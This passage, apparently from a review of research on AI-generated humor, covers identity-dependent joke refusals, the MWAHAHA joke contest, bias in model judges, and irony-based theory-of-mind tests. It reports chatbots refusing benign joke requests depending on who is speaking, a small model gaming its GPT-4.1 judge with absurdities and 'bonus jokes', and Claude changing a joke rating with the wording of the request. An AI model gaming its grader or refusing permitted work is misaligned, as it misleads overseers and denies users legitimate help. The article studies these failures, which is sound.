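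Specifying a Black speaker removed many of the refusals. Every model except Grok refused less often when the speaker belonged to the target's group, and this held for all 33 identities, including white, wealthy and straight people. The models therefore responded differently depending on who was speaking, much as the people in Thai's studies did. Some of the comedians might have had fewer refusals if they had told the chatbot who they were, although GPT-4o still refused nearly half of the requests for a Black speaker joking about a Black person.

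### Judging intentions and reactions

Refusals show what a model will write, not what it predicts about people. In the second task, Kim and colleagues gave the models finished jokes and asked about the speaker's intent. The prompt stated only that one kind of person told a joke to another, and the model had to answer that the intent was benign, malicious or uncertain. They used 400 jokes that don't mention any social group, and changed only the speaker and listener. The five models called the intent malicious this often:

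| Speaker to listener | As listed | Roles reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy to poor | 51.5% | 31.2% |
| Able-bodied to disabled | 46.2% | 21.4% |
| White to Black | 39.2% | 25.6% |
| Straight to gay | 32.5% | 19.8% |

To compare models, the researchers scored a malicious answer as 1, an uncertain one as 0 and a benign one as −1, then averaged the difference in score when the speaker and listener swapped identities over all the jokes. The average size of this difference across identity pairs was between 0.07 and 0.20, depending on the model. It rose to between 0.29 and 0.39 for jokes that demean a group that neither person belongs to. For example, the models labeled the intent malicious 73.1% of the time when white speakers told Black listeners jokes about Chinese people, and 44.3% of the time when Black speakers told them to white listeners.

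The models rarely answered "uncertain", even though the prompt gave only a label for each of the two people. The prompt may have led them to use the labels. People don't normally mention that a speaker is able-bodied and a listener disabled unless it matters to the story, so a human reader might also suspect something unpleasant is coming.

In the third task, the models played the listener and wrote a reply to each joke. GPT-4o rated the warmth of each reply from 1 to 5. The average was 3.07 when the speaker came from a more powerful group than the listener and 3.65 when the speaker came from a less powerful one. Replies were generally warmest between friends and coolest when a subordinate joked with a boss.

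Human annotators who rated 400 of the replies found a gap in the same direction, but theirs was 0.78 points and GPT-4o's was 1.16, so GPT-4o as a judge probably overestimates the difference. The annotators rated only the replies, so their ratings don't show how real listeners would have reacted to the jokes.

A more serious problem with this task is that at least some of the gap may come from models refusing to play the listener, rather than predicting that the listener would be offended. In one of the paper's examples, the model is supposed to play a listener who is Black, Mexican, Jewish, blind and poor, among other things. It refuses to write a reply, citing discomfort with offensive jokes about groups, and GPT-4o scored this as the listener rejecting the joke.

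### A rule, a stereotype or a guess about the audience

The differences in refusals seem to come mainly from a rule that the models learned in training. Comedians distinguish between punching up (mocking the powerful) and punching down (mocking people with less power), and the models mostly followed this distinction. Developers can also put the rule in a prompt. *HumorGen* (2026) includes the line "Punch UP at the powerful, not DOWN" in its prompt for a cynical comedian. Kim and colleagues included Grok because its training restricted it less, and its gaps were small for most pairs. This suggests that safety training causes much of the difference in the other models, although Grok's gap of 25 points between white and Black speakers needs another explanation.

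Whether the rule is unfair depends on the request. Kim and colleagues argue that a model should refuse malicious jokes regardless of who is joking about whom, and should stop blocking benign ones merely for mentioning a group. That seems right for malicious requests, where the user has stated a wish to belittle someone. But human listeners care who is telling a benign joke, and a model that treated all speakers alike would ignore that.

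A refusal rule can't explain the judgments about intent. The researchers used a newer version of Grok for this task, and its judgments differed the most between white and Black speakers telling jokes about a third group (a gap of 0.80, compared with 0.46 to 0.62 for the other models). The models may have learned these judgments from text in which powerful people mock weaker ones.

The models' answers could also be reasonable predictions of how people react. Listeners judge a joke about a group by whether the teller belongs to it, and a disabled person may have good reason to be wary of an able-bodied stranger's jokes. Kim and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same speakers, listeners and jokes, so we can't tell whether the models exaggerate people's reactions or predict them accurately.

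The best evidence of bias comes from the jokes that don't mention any group. The models also had to name each joke's style, and they labeled the jokes self-defeating 27.5% of the time when poor people were joking with wealthy ones, compared with 14.4% when the roles were reversed. For fat people joking with skinny ones, the figures were 29.9% and 20.5%. The jokes were identical and contained nothing about money or weight, so the models seem to associate poor and fat people with laughing at themselves.

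The clearest failures to model an audience came in the workshops, where comedians described a setting or culture and the chatbots barely changed their output. A shortage of Indian or Swedish comedy in the training text may explain even this better than an inability to reason about listeners.

### Newer models and current rules

No one appears to have repeated either study with the leading models of late 2026. In safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, released earlier that year, Anthropic found that the model rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics. A model like that would probably frustrate comedians less than the chatbots of 2023 did. But the result isn't specific to jokes, and a model that refuses less often can still treat speakers differently.

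A chat app's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, also affects the responses users get. Kim and colleagues replaced this with a single sentence telling the model to be a helpful assistant. Willison (2024) reported that the prompt for Claude 3 ruled out stereotyping, including negative stereotyping of majority groups. An instruction like that might shrink the gaps by making a model refuse more jokes about white or wealthy people, but the comedians would be unlikely to welcome more refusals.

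Some current rules still limit comedy no matter who asks for it. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tells the model not to curse unless the user asks for it or curses a lot, which a comedian can easily get around. It also tells the model to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. The model could still refuse to write a comedian's sketch about the president, even though the comedian would be punching up.

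## The MWAHAHA contest: writing many jokes and choosing one

In the caption contest and the card game, models mostly chose among jokes that people had written. In the 2026 MWAHAHA contest, models wrote new jokes and people voted on them. The name stands for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate", and the contest was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 teams entered.

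The main part of the contest called for short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Each joke had to either contain two words that rarely appear together or respond to a recent news headline. According to the contest's website, SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), these constraints make it hard to retrieve existing jokes from the web. For the words "hammer" and "laptop", one model wrote about a frozen laptop that runs perfectly after one firm tap with a hammer, but now flinches whenever its owner walks in.

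Few of the final prompts used word pairs. In *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026) report that 275 of the 300 prompts in each language gave only a headline. A system can't copy an existing joke about a new headline, but it can still reuse a familiar idea. The team tried ten versions of its system on a headline about Ryanair cutting a million seats in Spain, and five of the answers mention passengers standing or leaning, a stock joke about budget airlines.

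Voters saw two systems' jokes for the same prompt and picked the funnier one. Anyone on the internet could vote, and the organizers also paid annotators, according to MWAHAHA's *Results*. They converted the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, which comes from chess, the chance that system A beats system B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A system with a 40-point lead over another wins about 56% of the votes between them, and one with a 200-point lead wins about 76%. Systems shared a rank when there were too few votes to tell them apart. Both jokes in each vote came from competing systems, so the ratings don't show how the jokes compare with ones that people write.

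### A simple prompt ties for first

The organizers entered a baseline of their own, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts. It tied for first in every part of the contest. The table compares it with two more elaborate systems, RAGthoven from Šuppa's team and lmfaoooo from Tikhonov and Ivanov:

| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
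| lmfaoooo | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |
| Highest rating | 1081 | 1182 | 1120 |
| Systems tied for first | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Systems ranked | 33 | 16 | 21 |

The nine tied systems in English are within 47 points of one another. Even if the ratings were exact, the first of them would beat the ninth in only 57% of votes. This may be partly because voters' tastes differ, which pushes every result toward 50%.

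RAGthoven divides the work among four prompts. In the first, the model plans a joke, including the expectation to set up and how to break it, with four jokes from a small collection as inspiration. In the second, it writes 12 versions. In the third, it criticizes them and rewrites one or two, and in the fourth, it picks the winner. Šuppa and colleagues also built versions in which the model could call these steps as tools, up to 36 times per joke, but saw no consistent improvement when they compared the results on 12 prompts.

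The contest doesn't isolate the effect of these steps, because RAGthoven's entry used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the baseline used Gemini. A fair test would also give Claude a simple prompt. Still, the English result doesn't suggest that the extra steps helped, and the 42-point lead in Spanish is within the margin of error.

### Fifty jokes for each prompt

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that the main difficulty is now choosing a joke rather than writing one. Current models can produce many plausible jokes, but they can't reliably predict which one an audience will like best. Their system therefore writes 50 jokes for each prompt and chooses one.

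Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5) write the jokes by listing associations with the headline or the two words, expanding and refining the list, and combining associations. To get more variety, the researchers also ask for unlikely answers, as in Verbalized Sampling. A program then discards jokes that break the rules and keeps one from each group of near-duplicates.

Tikhonov and Ivanov used three collections of human preferences to learn what people like. One comes from Reddit votes and another from paid raters. The third comes from their website, Humor Arena, where visitors made 2,543 comparisons between one-liners written by models.

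For each pair of jokes in the training data, a language model wrote seven to ten short descriptions of how the two differ. The researchers grouped the thousands of descriptions and reduced them to 17 features, such as a clear punchline, economy of words and dark humor. A model can then compare any two jokes by scoring each feature from 0 (the second joke fits it better) to 1 (the first fits it better).

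In the paper's example, the first joke is about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets the order. In the second, a friend has a fear of pi, which the teller calls irrational. The model's score is 0.95 for a fresh perspective and 0 for wordplay. A regression on people's choices determines how much each feature counts. For an audience that loves puns, it would give wordplay a large weight and might pick the second joke.

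Finally, the system compares the candidate jokes for a prompt in pairs and combines the results into a ranking. Fifty jokes make 1,225 possible pairs, so it compares only some of them. It then enters the top-ranked joke in the contest.

The table shows how often three methods predicted which of two jokes people preferred:

| Source of the preferences | Ask a model which joke is better | Score each joke's features separately | Compare the two jokes' features |
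|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 41% | 63% | 83% |
| Paid raters | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| Humor Arena | 37% | 45% | 77% |

Comparing features worked best on all three, but the scores for the plain question are oddly low. It matched the paid raters' choices about 32% of the time, while random guessing would match 50%. If the model always picked one of the two jokes, reversing its answers would match about 68%, more than the feature method did. The scores may be so low because ties or unusable answers counted as mistakes, but Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain them.

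### Is choosing the hard part?

They did not run the test their claim needs, which is to have people compare the joke the system chose with one picked at random from the same 50. If choosing is the main difficulty, people should prefer the chosen joke far more often.

A rough calculation suggests how much a system could gain by choosing the best of many jokes. When Tikhonov and Ivanov trained their method on Humor Arena, it correctly predicted 61% of the preferences in each of the other two collections. If it was equally accurate for the contest's voters, and both its scores and the voters' opinions follow bell curves, the best-scoring of 50 jokes would beat a random one from the same pool in about 71% of votes. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 155 rating points, more than three times the spread among the nine tied English systems.

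The contest results show no such advantage over the baseline. The average joke in the pool may have been much weaker than the baseline's jokes, or the 50 jokes may have been too similar for the choice to matter. The method may also have matched the voters' preferences poorly. Tikhonov and Ivanov had planned to adjust it to those preferences after a trial round, but the contest's procedures didn't allow this, so they used the preferences of Humor Arena's visitors for all three languages. Nothing in the method was specific to Chinese readers, yet its best result relative to the baseline was a 28-point lead in Chinese, which could be chance.

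Preferences partly carried over between groups. Weights from the paid raters predicted 72% of the Reddit preferences and 66% of those on Humor Arena, while weights from Reddit were hardly better than chance on the other two (52% and 51%). Tikhonov and Ivanov take this as evidence that audiences differ, but the collections also contain different jokes. People wrote the Reddit jokes and models wrote the Humor Arena ones, so a feature that matters for one kind may not matter for the other. Showing the same jokes to both audiences would settle this.

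Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, produced up to 50 candidates per prompt in 15 comic styles, then chose among them by combining an automatic ranking with human judgment. They ranked second in Chinese, behind the eight systems tied for first. They may have fallen short despite the human judgment because their taste differed from the voters' or because their candidates were weaker.

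If Tikhonov and Ivanov are right, a model can identify that one joke is fresher and another has better wordplay, but it fails to predict which of these qualities matters more to the audience. GPT-4o had a similar problem with the caption contest and did better after training on the crowd's choices. In both cases the improvement came from records of what people had liked, rather than from reasoning about the audience.

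But the models that wrote the 50 jokes had no description of the voters. If the best joke for an audience depends on something only that audience knows, it may not be among the 50 to choose from.

### Writing for Gen Z

Kim and Chilton designed *HumorSkills* to write captions for Instagram pictures that would be funny to Gen Z, people born from about the late 1990s on. The system first has GPT-4o describe a picture in detail and look for anything odd. GPT-4o then connects the picture to conflicts from young people's lives, such as a bad group project or a breakup. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 80 popular Instagram captions writes 30 new ones. Finally, a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned to judge humor as a Gen Z reader would, picks the best five.

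The system wrote the highest-rated caption in the study, "minecraft character looking ahh", for a picture of a bearded man whose head looks square. To get the joke, readers need to know that "ahh" is slang for "ass" and that characters in the video game Minecraft have square heads.

The researchers recruited 32 people through a university, asking for Gen Z fans of this kind of humor. The raters scored each caption from 1 (not funny) to 5 (very funny) without knowing that AI was involved. GPT-4o's own captions averaged 2.06, the system's 2.27 and the most popular human captions 2.35. The system closed about 73% of the gap between GPT-4o and the human captions. The remaining difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), so it is too early to say the system is as funny as people. All three averages were below 3, the score for "somewhat funny".

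In two more studies, the system beat GPT-4o on ordinary photographs (2.19 to 1.90) and on museum art (2.18 to 2.00). For an abstract painting of crossing lines, it joked that this is how your charger looks when you leave it for five seconds.

These results don't show that information about the audience caused the improvement. The system also analyzed the pictures in more detail and wrote more candidates than GPT-4o did, and Kim and Chilton did not test the parts separately. Testing the captions on older readers would help to show whether the system had become better at captions in general or had only adapted to Gen Z, in which case older readers would like the new captions less.

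Kim and Chilton believe that the clearest way to improve the system is to choose the final caption better, because many captions don't connect to the picture or don't make sense. Their view agrees with Tikhonov and Ivanov's. Some captions also misjudged the tone. For a picture of a runner smoking a cigarette, the system wrote a joke about a race to the hospital. Raters preferred the human caption, which said he was playing on "max difficulty".

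### Moving a joke to another audience

Someone with a good joke for the wrong audience can also rewrite it. *Context-Adaptive Humor Rewriting* (Tsai, Chen and Hsu, 2026) describes a system that tries to change a joke's setting but keep what makes it work. A language model breaks the joke into simple logical statements, such as who arrives late and who asks which question. It replaces the people and objects with equivalents from the new setting, then turns the statements back into prose. A reader can check what changed in the list of replacements.

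In the original joke, three students miss an exam and blame a flat tire. The professor lets them take a makeup exam with a single question: which tire? They give different answers and all fail. In the version for a technology company, three engineers miss a quarterly review and blame a module crash, and the director asks them which module crashed.

Three people in Taiwan commented on the new version. They agreed that it kept the logic of the original and was not offensive, but one found it less vivid, another found it somewhat predictable, and the third thought the technical terms made it less immediate. Every listener knows that a car has four tires, so the trap in the original is obvious as soon as the professor asks the question. The new version kept the relations between the characters, but listeners have no such picture of a company's software modules.

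In this small pilot, Tsai and colleagues did not collect numerical ratings, compare the system with a plain request to rewrite the joke, or report whether their participants worked in technology.

### Why a model is a poor judge

Human votes are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a model judge the jokes instead. Agrawal and Mamidi tested this practice in *Does Bigger Mean Funnier?* (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Computational Humor*, CHum 2026). Five versions of the open model Qwen3, with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, wrote jokes on 50 themes.

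The model judge ranked the five versions in exact order of size, with the largest as the funniest. Human annotators found no significant overall difference. When Agrawal and Mamidi kept only the themes on which the annotators agreed, people preferred the largest model (p = 0.039). Larger models may therefore be a little funnier, but the judge's ranking made the difference look clearer than it was.

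A random ranking would put five models in order of size only once in 120 times, so the judge was probably responding to something that changes with size. That might have been humor, but the length and order of the jokes also biased the judge much more than they biased people. Researchers can cancel out the effect of order by showing the judge each pair in both orders, but this doesn't remove the effect of length.

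*Small But Funny* (2024) had earlier found the same preference for length in a model critic. People and the critic compared funny texts in pairs, and in about 20% to 25% of cases, the critic chose the longer text when people had chosen the shorter one. This is a serious flaw when judging jokes, since extra words often give away or bury the punchline.

A judge's biases do more damage when it chooses among many jokes, because it may pick the one it overrates most. Training a model on the judge's scores makes this worse. A forum post, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, describes an attempt to train a small Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 scoring its jokes. When GPT-4.1 scored only how funny they were, Qwen repeated classic jokes. After the scoring was changed to reward originality too, Qwen produced absurdities and added "bonus jokes" at the end,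 which GPT-4.1 rated highly. The scores rose steadily, but the author did not find the results funny.

One reader of the post found that Claude's rating of one of these jokes changed with the wording of the request. Claude gave the joke 6 out of 10 but couldn't explain it. When the reader mentioned that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave it 3 and pointed out that its parts didn't fit together.

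### Leaderboards without voters

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) used model judges to rank nine models on the contest's English prompts. In their own trials, some judges gave nearly every joke the same score, some favored jokes by models from their own family, and some preferred longer jokes. The researchers excluded judges with these faults, required the rest to analyze each joke's methods and delivery, and swapped the order of the jokes.

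With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, GPT-5 came first with a rating of 1308, followed by Kimi K2 with 1157 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1115. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked 34 of the 36 pairs of models in the same order. The ranking is therefore stable across the two judges, but they could agree because they share a bias.

The best evidence for the ranking is a comparison of the model judges with three people on 90 pairs of jokes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.42 among the three people, 0.43 with Llama included, and 0.51 between the two model judges. Llama therefore agreed with these people about as well as they agreed with one another. But a bias that is hard to detect in 90 pairs can still change the order of similar models over 10,800 comparisons, as may have happened in the Qwen3 study.

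The size of the leaderboard's gaps is also a reason for caution. According to the leaderboard, GPT-5 should beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about 75% of the time. In the human contest, Tikhonov and Ivanov's system, which used GPT-5 along with two Claude models, only tied with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in English. This doesn't refute the leaderboard, because the systems and models differ, but the human votes didn't show such a large gap.

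HumorGen-7B, a small model that Ajayi and Mitra fine-tuned for humor themselves and describe in *HumorGen*, finished fourth, ahead of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the much larger GPT OSS 120B. On a second set of prompts, which they also created, it finished third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that specialized training can make up for a model's small size. That is plausible, but it needs a test with human voters, because the training may have taught the model a style that model judges rate highly. The leaderboard is more convincing at the top and bottom, where GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons and Qwen 2.5 7B won 6.5%.

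### Roasts and live audiences

In *The Roast of GPT4o*, another paper from the 2026 workshop proceedings, Lemmens, Genette and colleagues compared AI jokes with human ones. They mixed passages by GPT-4o with passages from televised celebrity roasts, where comedians take turns insulting a guest of honor. Participants who didn't know the source of each passage rated the AI and human insults about equally.

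Professional comedians complained that chatbots gave them bland material, but they were judging whether they could use it on stage. The participants in the roast study read short passages without the performers' voices, timing or reputations, which probably hurt the human jokes more than the AI ones. Finding no significant difference also doesn't prove that human and AI jokes are equally funny.

*Comparing Jokes Generated by Witscript and a Human Expert* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) measured an audience's laughter instead of asking for ratings. Jokes by Witscript, a program that Toplyn created, got as much laughter as those by a professional writer. Kim and Chilton also mention a study of live improvised comedy in which audiences liked GPT-4's jokes nearly as much as the comedians' own. The comedians chose which of GPT-4's jokes to perform, so people supplied the judgment that Tikhonov and Ivanov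 tried to automate.

In the roast study, both people and AI-detection programs had trouble telling who had written what, even though GPT-4o kept using certain phrases to imitate the comedians. A reader who sees only a few passages is unlikely to notice the repetition.

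## Irony stories: do humor tests measure theory of mind?

If jokes can measure theory of mind, they should first work on people, who differ in how well they read one another. Some psychologists have looked for a link by checking whether people prefer jokes that involve more minds. Others have checked whether people who have trouble reading minds also understand fewer jokes.

### Counting the minds in a joke

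Dunbar, Launay and Curry (2016), in *The Complexity of Jokes Is Limited by Cognitive Constraints on Mentalizing*, counted the mental states a listener has to track. Every spoken joke starts with two, the comedian's and the listener's, and each character whose thoughts matter adds another. The University of Oxford's *A scale of humorousness* reports that raters scored 65 jokes, about a third of them factual remarks, from one to four. The raters were 55 undergraduates at the London School of Economics, according to Neuroscience News' *It's No Laughing Matter*.

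The students found jokes funnier as the number of mental states in them rose to five, but jokes with six or seven were rare and much less funny. Five is also about as many as a typical adult can follow, as in "I wonder if Peter wants Jane to know why Rosie hopes James will believe her".

Dunbar and Stirling-Middleton (2024), in *Why cartoons make (some of) us smile*, tested the idea again at the Cartoon Museum in London, where 3,380 visitors saw 19 pairs of cartoons and picked the funnier one in each. In one cartoon, a bossy woman talks to a mermaid while warning her husband not to show any interest. Counting the viewer's, this cartoon involves four mental states. Visitors tended to prefer the cartoon with more mental states, especially when the difference was larger. The published statistics imply that this difference explains about 12% of the variation in preferences.

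The number of visitors makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone saw the same 19 pairs of cartoons. The analysis treated each pair as about 12 separate results, one for each combination of age group and gender. The cartoons also differed in topic and style, and a few especially good ones with many characters could have produced much of the effect.

The count also leaves out some of what a joke requires. The riddle about the elephant and the watermelon has no characters, so it would score two, the same as the pun about the two-tired bicycle. But the riddle's teller has to give the listener a false belief and predict the reply. Both studies compare jokes rather than people, so they can't show whether someone who is good at reading minds understands more jokes.

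### A cartoon test for people

*Assessing Theory of Mind by Humor* (Aykan and Nalçacı, 2018) presents a cartoon test for comparing people's theory of mind. Nine experts judged whether a viewer had to understand someone's thoughts, feelings or social relations to get each cartoon. The final version has 25 cartoons that require this and 10 that don't. People rate how funny each cartoon is, then choose its main meaning from four options, including "meaningless". Nobody got all 25 theory-of-mind cartoons right, so the test is hard enough to show differences among healthy adults.

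To check that it measures theory of mind, the researchers gave 103 students a questionnaire about autistic traits, such as difficulty in social situations. They compared the 37 students with the highest scores to the other 66:

| Cartoons | Fewer autistic traits | More autistic traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (25) | 18.08 right (72.3%) | 16.97 right (67.9%) | 4.4 points |
| Other (10) | 6.83 right (68.3%) | 6.38 right (63.8%) | 4.5 points |

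In Aykan and Nalçacı's study, students with more autistic traits scored lower both on cartoons that required theory of mind and on cartoons that didn't, and the two gaps were practically the same size. Aykan and Nalçacı concluded that these students had trouble only with the theory-of-mind cartoons, because only that gap was statistically significant (p = 0.034, compared with 0.289 for the other cartoons). But the difference in significance may be due to the number of cartoons, since the 25 theory-of-mind cartoons give a more precise score than the 10 others. These students may have been slightly worse at explaining cartoons of any kind.

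Across all 103 students, the correlation between autistic traits and the theory-of-mind score was −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation and could be due to chance. The researchers didn't compare their test with an established test of theory of mind. They calculated its reliability from the funniness ratings, not from the answers about meaning.

They cite stronger evidence from Samson and Hegenloh (2010), who compared autistic adults with other adults. Both groups enjoyed visual puns about equally, but the autistic adults enjoyed theory-of-mind cartoons less. The link between theory of mind and enjoying humor is harder to find among people in general. In *A Complexity Science Account of Humor*, people rated visual puns funnier when they required theory of mind, but people's theory-of-mind scores did not predict how funny they found the puns overall.

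### One remark in fourteen settings

Irony may be a better test of theory of mind than jokes in general. If a friend praises your ugly T-shirt, the friend may be teasing you or telling a kind lie. The words and the shirt are the same in both cases, but only a teasing friend expects you to notice that the praise is insincere.

Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, used this difference to test models. They wrote 14 versions of each of ten short stories. In one story, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera, and Amy later says, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The versions are:

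| Versions | What changes |
|---|---|
| Five outcomes | The show goes anywhere from very well to very badly |
| Three surface cues | Quotation marks around "superb", a line break before the remark, or the word "however" |
| One echo | Cathy predicts a superb performance before the show |
| One with stated knowledge | The story says that both women know they sang badly |
| Two with an uninformed listener | Amy makes the remark to Bob, who missed the show |
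| Two with a lie | Amy makes the remark to a strict director who may dismiss her |

Guo and colleagues asked five questions about each story. Is the remark ironic? Does Amy believe the show went well? Does she want the listener to believe it? Will the listener believe it? Does she expect the listener to believe it? The stories were all in Chinese. Each of 300 Chinese-speaking adults answered the questions for 14 stories, and ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, answered them for all 140.

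| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Speaker's belief | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Speaker's intent | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Listener's reaction | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Speaker's expectation | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models did better than people on every question except the one about irony, where they answered yes too often. They recognized about 99% of the ironic remarks, compared with 87% for people, but they also called 67% to 78% of the other remarks ironic, compared with 38% for people. Judging by the counts, 40 of the 60 stories without irony had the uninformed listener or the lie. A model that called only those 40 ironic would be wrong on 67% of the 60.

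To separate the ability to recognize irony from a habit of saying yes, the researchers used signal detection theory. They converted the share of ironic remarks recognized (H) and the share of other remarks wrongly called ironic (F) into positions on a bell curve, z(H) and z(F). Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A negative bias means a tendency to say yes. People had a sensitivity of 1.42 and a bias of −0.41. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 1.76 and a bias of −1.36, so it was somewhat better at telling the two kinds of remark apart but far too likely to call a remark ironic. The lead in sensitivity is fragile because the models missed at most about one of the 80 ironic remarks, and with so few misses a single answer can change the score a lot. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had the same two rates after rounding but sensitivities of 2.07 and 1.81.

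### What came apart

The clearest example is the version in which Amy lies to the director to avoid blame. The models' average rating of how much she wants the listener to believe her rose from 0.14 in the ordinary ironic version to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. The models' ratings therefore reflected the lie, and more clearly than people's did. People also became much less likely to call the remark ironic, but the models' irony ratings fell much less.

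Guo and colleagues conclude that the models look for a conflict between the remark and the facts, and don't use what they infer about the speaker. They also write that the models lack second-order theory of mind, the ability to work out what one person thinks another person believes. Their own results count against this, because the models did better than people on the question about the speaker's expectation, which they designed to measure that ability.

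The prompt may also have contributed. It defined the irony rating only as the probability that the remark was "irony or sarcasm". It also instructed the models to keep this rating consistent with their answers about belief and intent when a remark differed from the speaker's true attitude. A lie also differs from the speaker's true attitude, so a model could have taken that instruction as a reason to rate lies as ironic. A prompt that explained that an ironic speaker wants the listener to notice the mismatch would show whether the models misunderstood the term or failed to combine what they had inferred.

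A loose definition of irony doesn't fully explain the models' ratings, though. When the show went smoothly and the audience clapped politely, the models gave Amy's remark an average irony rating of 0.38. When Cathy sang off key in one solo, the rating was 0.93 or higher, and it hardly changed when the audience booed. People's ratings rose gradually, from 0.09 for the best show to 0.85 for the worst. The models seem to treat even a slight mismatch as irony, much as they found puns in sentences that no longer contained one.

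*No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* argues that understanding irony can require complex reasoning about beliefs, but that people may use simpler cues when these are good enough. A model that uses a shortcut may therefore be doing something people also do. The problem is that the models kept using the shortcut when the speaker was lying.

### Familiar tests and altered ones

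In an earlier comparison, Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a set of established theory-of-mind tests. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better than them on irony and other non-literal language. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Guo and colleagues' result, because a model that calls nearly every mismatch ironic can do very well on a test that contains no lies.

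GPT-4 may also have seen the tests in training. When Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions, it scored about 10 points below people on every task. Kosinski (2024) had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write 40 new false-belief stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. So memorization can't explain all of GPT-4's success, but the published tests probably overstated its ability.

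Models released since then reason at length before they answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether this helps when a familiar task changes. The researchers wrote new stories based on the kinds of change that had led GPT-3.5 to wrong answers, such as making the bag of popcorn transparent. A model got full marks only if both its answer and explanation were right.

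In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it and writes a label on it. He then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself, since Jake had packed the box and written the label himself.

There were 14 questions. Nearly every model failed the four that covered two of the seven kinds of change. On the other ten, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. Claude was the only model whose reasoning the researchers could switch off, so this comparison is their best evidence that reasoning itself improved the score. They think reasoning helped Claude find answers it was already capable of finding, rather than giving it a new way to think about minds.

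In one of the stories that remained hard, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This was wrong, apparently because the flower is in plain view and Adu would see it on entering the room. De Haan and colleagues suggest that such changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene.

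Reasoning also led two models to miss a sarcastic remark. In another of the tests, a child who is cleaning the kitchen accidentally covers it in flour. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude with reasoning and Grok 3 Mini both considered sarcasm but concluded that the father hadn't seen the mess yet. Claude without reasoning got the story right. Missing the sarcasm is the opposite of the error made by Guo and colleagues' models, which interpreted remarks as ironic too readily.

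A model that is good at irony may still do poorly on other theory-of-mind tasks. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on non-literal language, but the median score was about 20% on tasks about what another person can perceive. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the models were making systematic mistakes. They had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made these tasks harder.

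### Acting on what they infer

As Riemer and colleagues argued, story questions also don't test whether a model acts on what it infers. Llama-2 hardly used its own predictions in their rock, paper, scissors experiment, but two newer studies suggest that the gap between prediction and action has narrowed.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) placed models in a text-based game where players watch objects move between containers while characters enter and leave a room. At the end of a turn, one player must name what is in a container, and a right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that, the model can do nothing, or it can give up half a point to tell someone the answer or ask for it. It should tell its teammate the answer if the teammate left before the last move, but not if the teammate saw everything.

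Without reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than guessing. The newest ones matched ten human players at tracking what others knew, but they couldn't tell when they themselves lacked information. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect at both. Models without reasoning were especially prone to speak when they should have kept quiet, for example by giving the answer to a teammate who already had it. A joke teller makes a similar mistake by explaining a punchline that the listener has already understood.

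Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, returned to rock, paper, scissors, this time with opponents that adapted. Some opponents followed their own habits, while more sophisticated ones tried to anticipate the player's moves or the player's expectations of them. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and did better than the human participants.

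The researchers also used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 with an ordinary prompt and 27.8, about the same as people, when the prompt had it predict the employer's choice first. This suggests it could make better use of a prediction once it had written one down. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved, from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better predictions can't be the whole explanation.

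These results suggest that the finding about Llama-2 is out of date, at least for games with clear rules. Jokes have no rules that define success, and the teller usually learns whether a joke worked only after telling it.

### What a humor score would have to show

A humor score would need to pass three checks before researchers could treat it as a measure of theory of mind.

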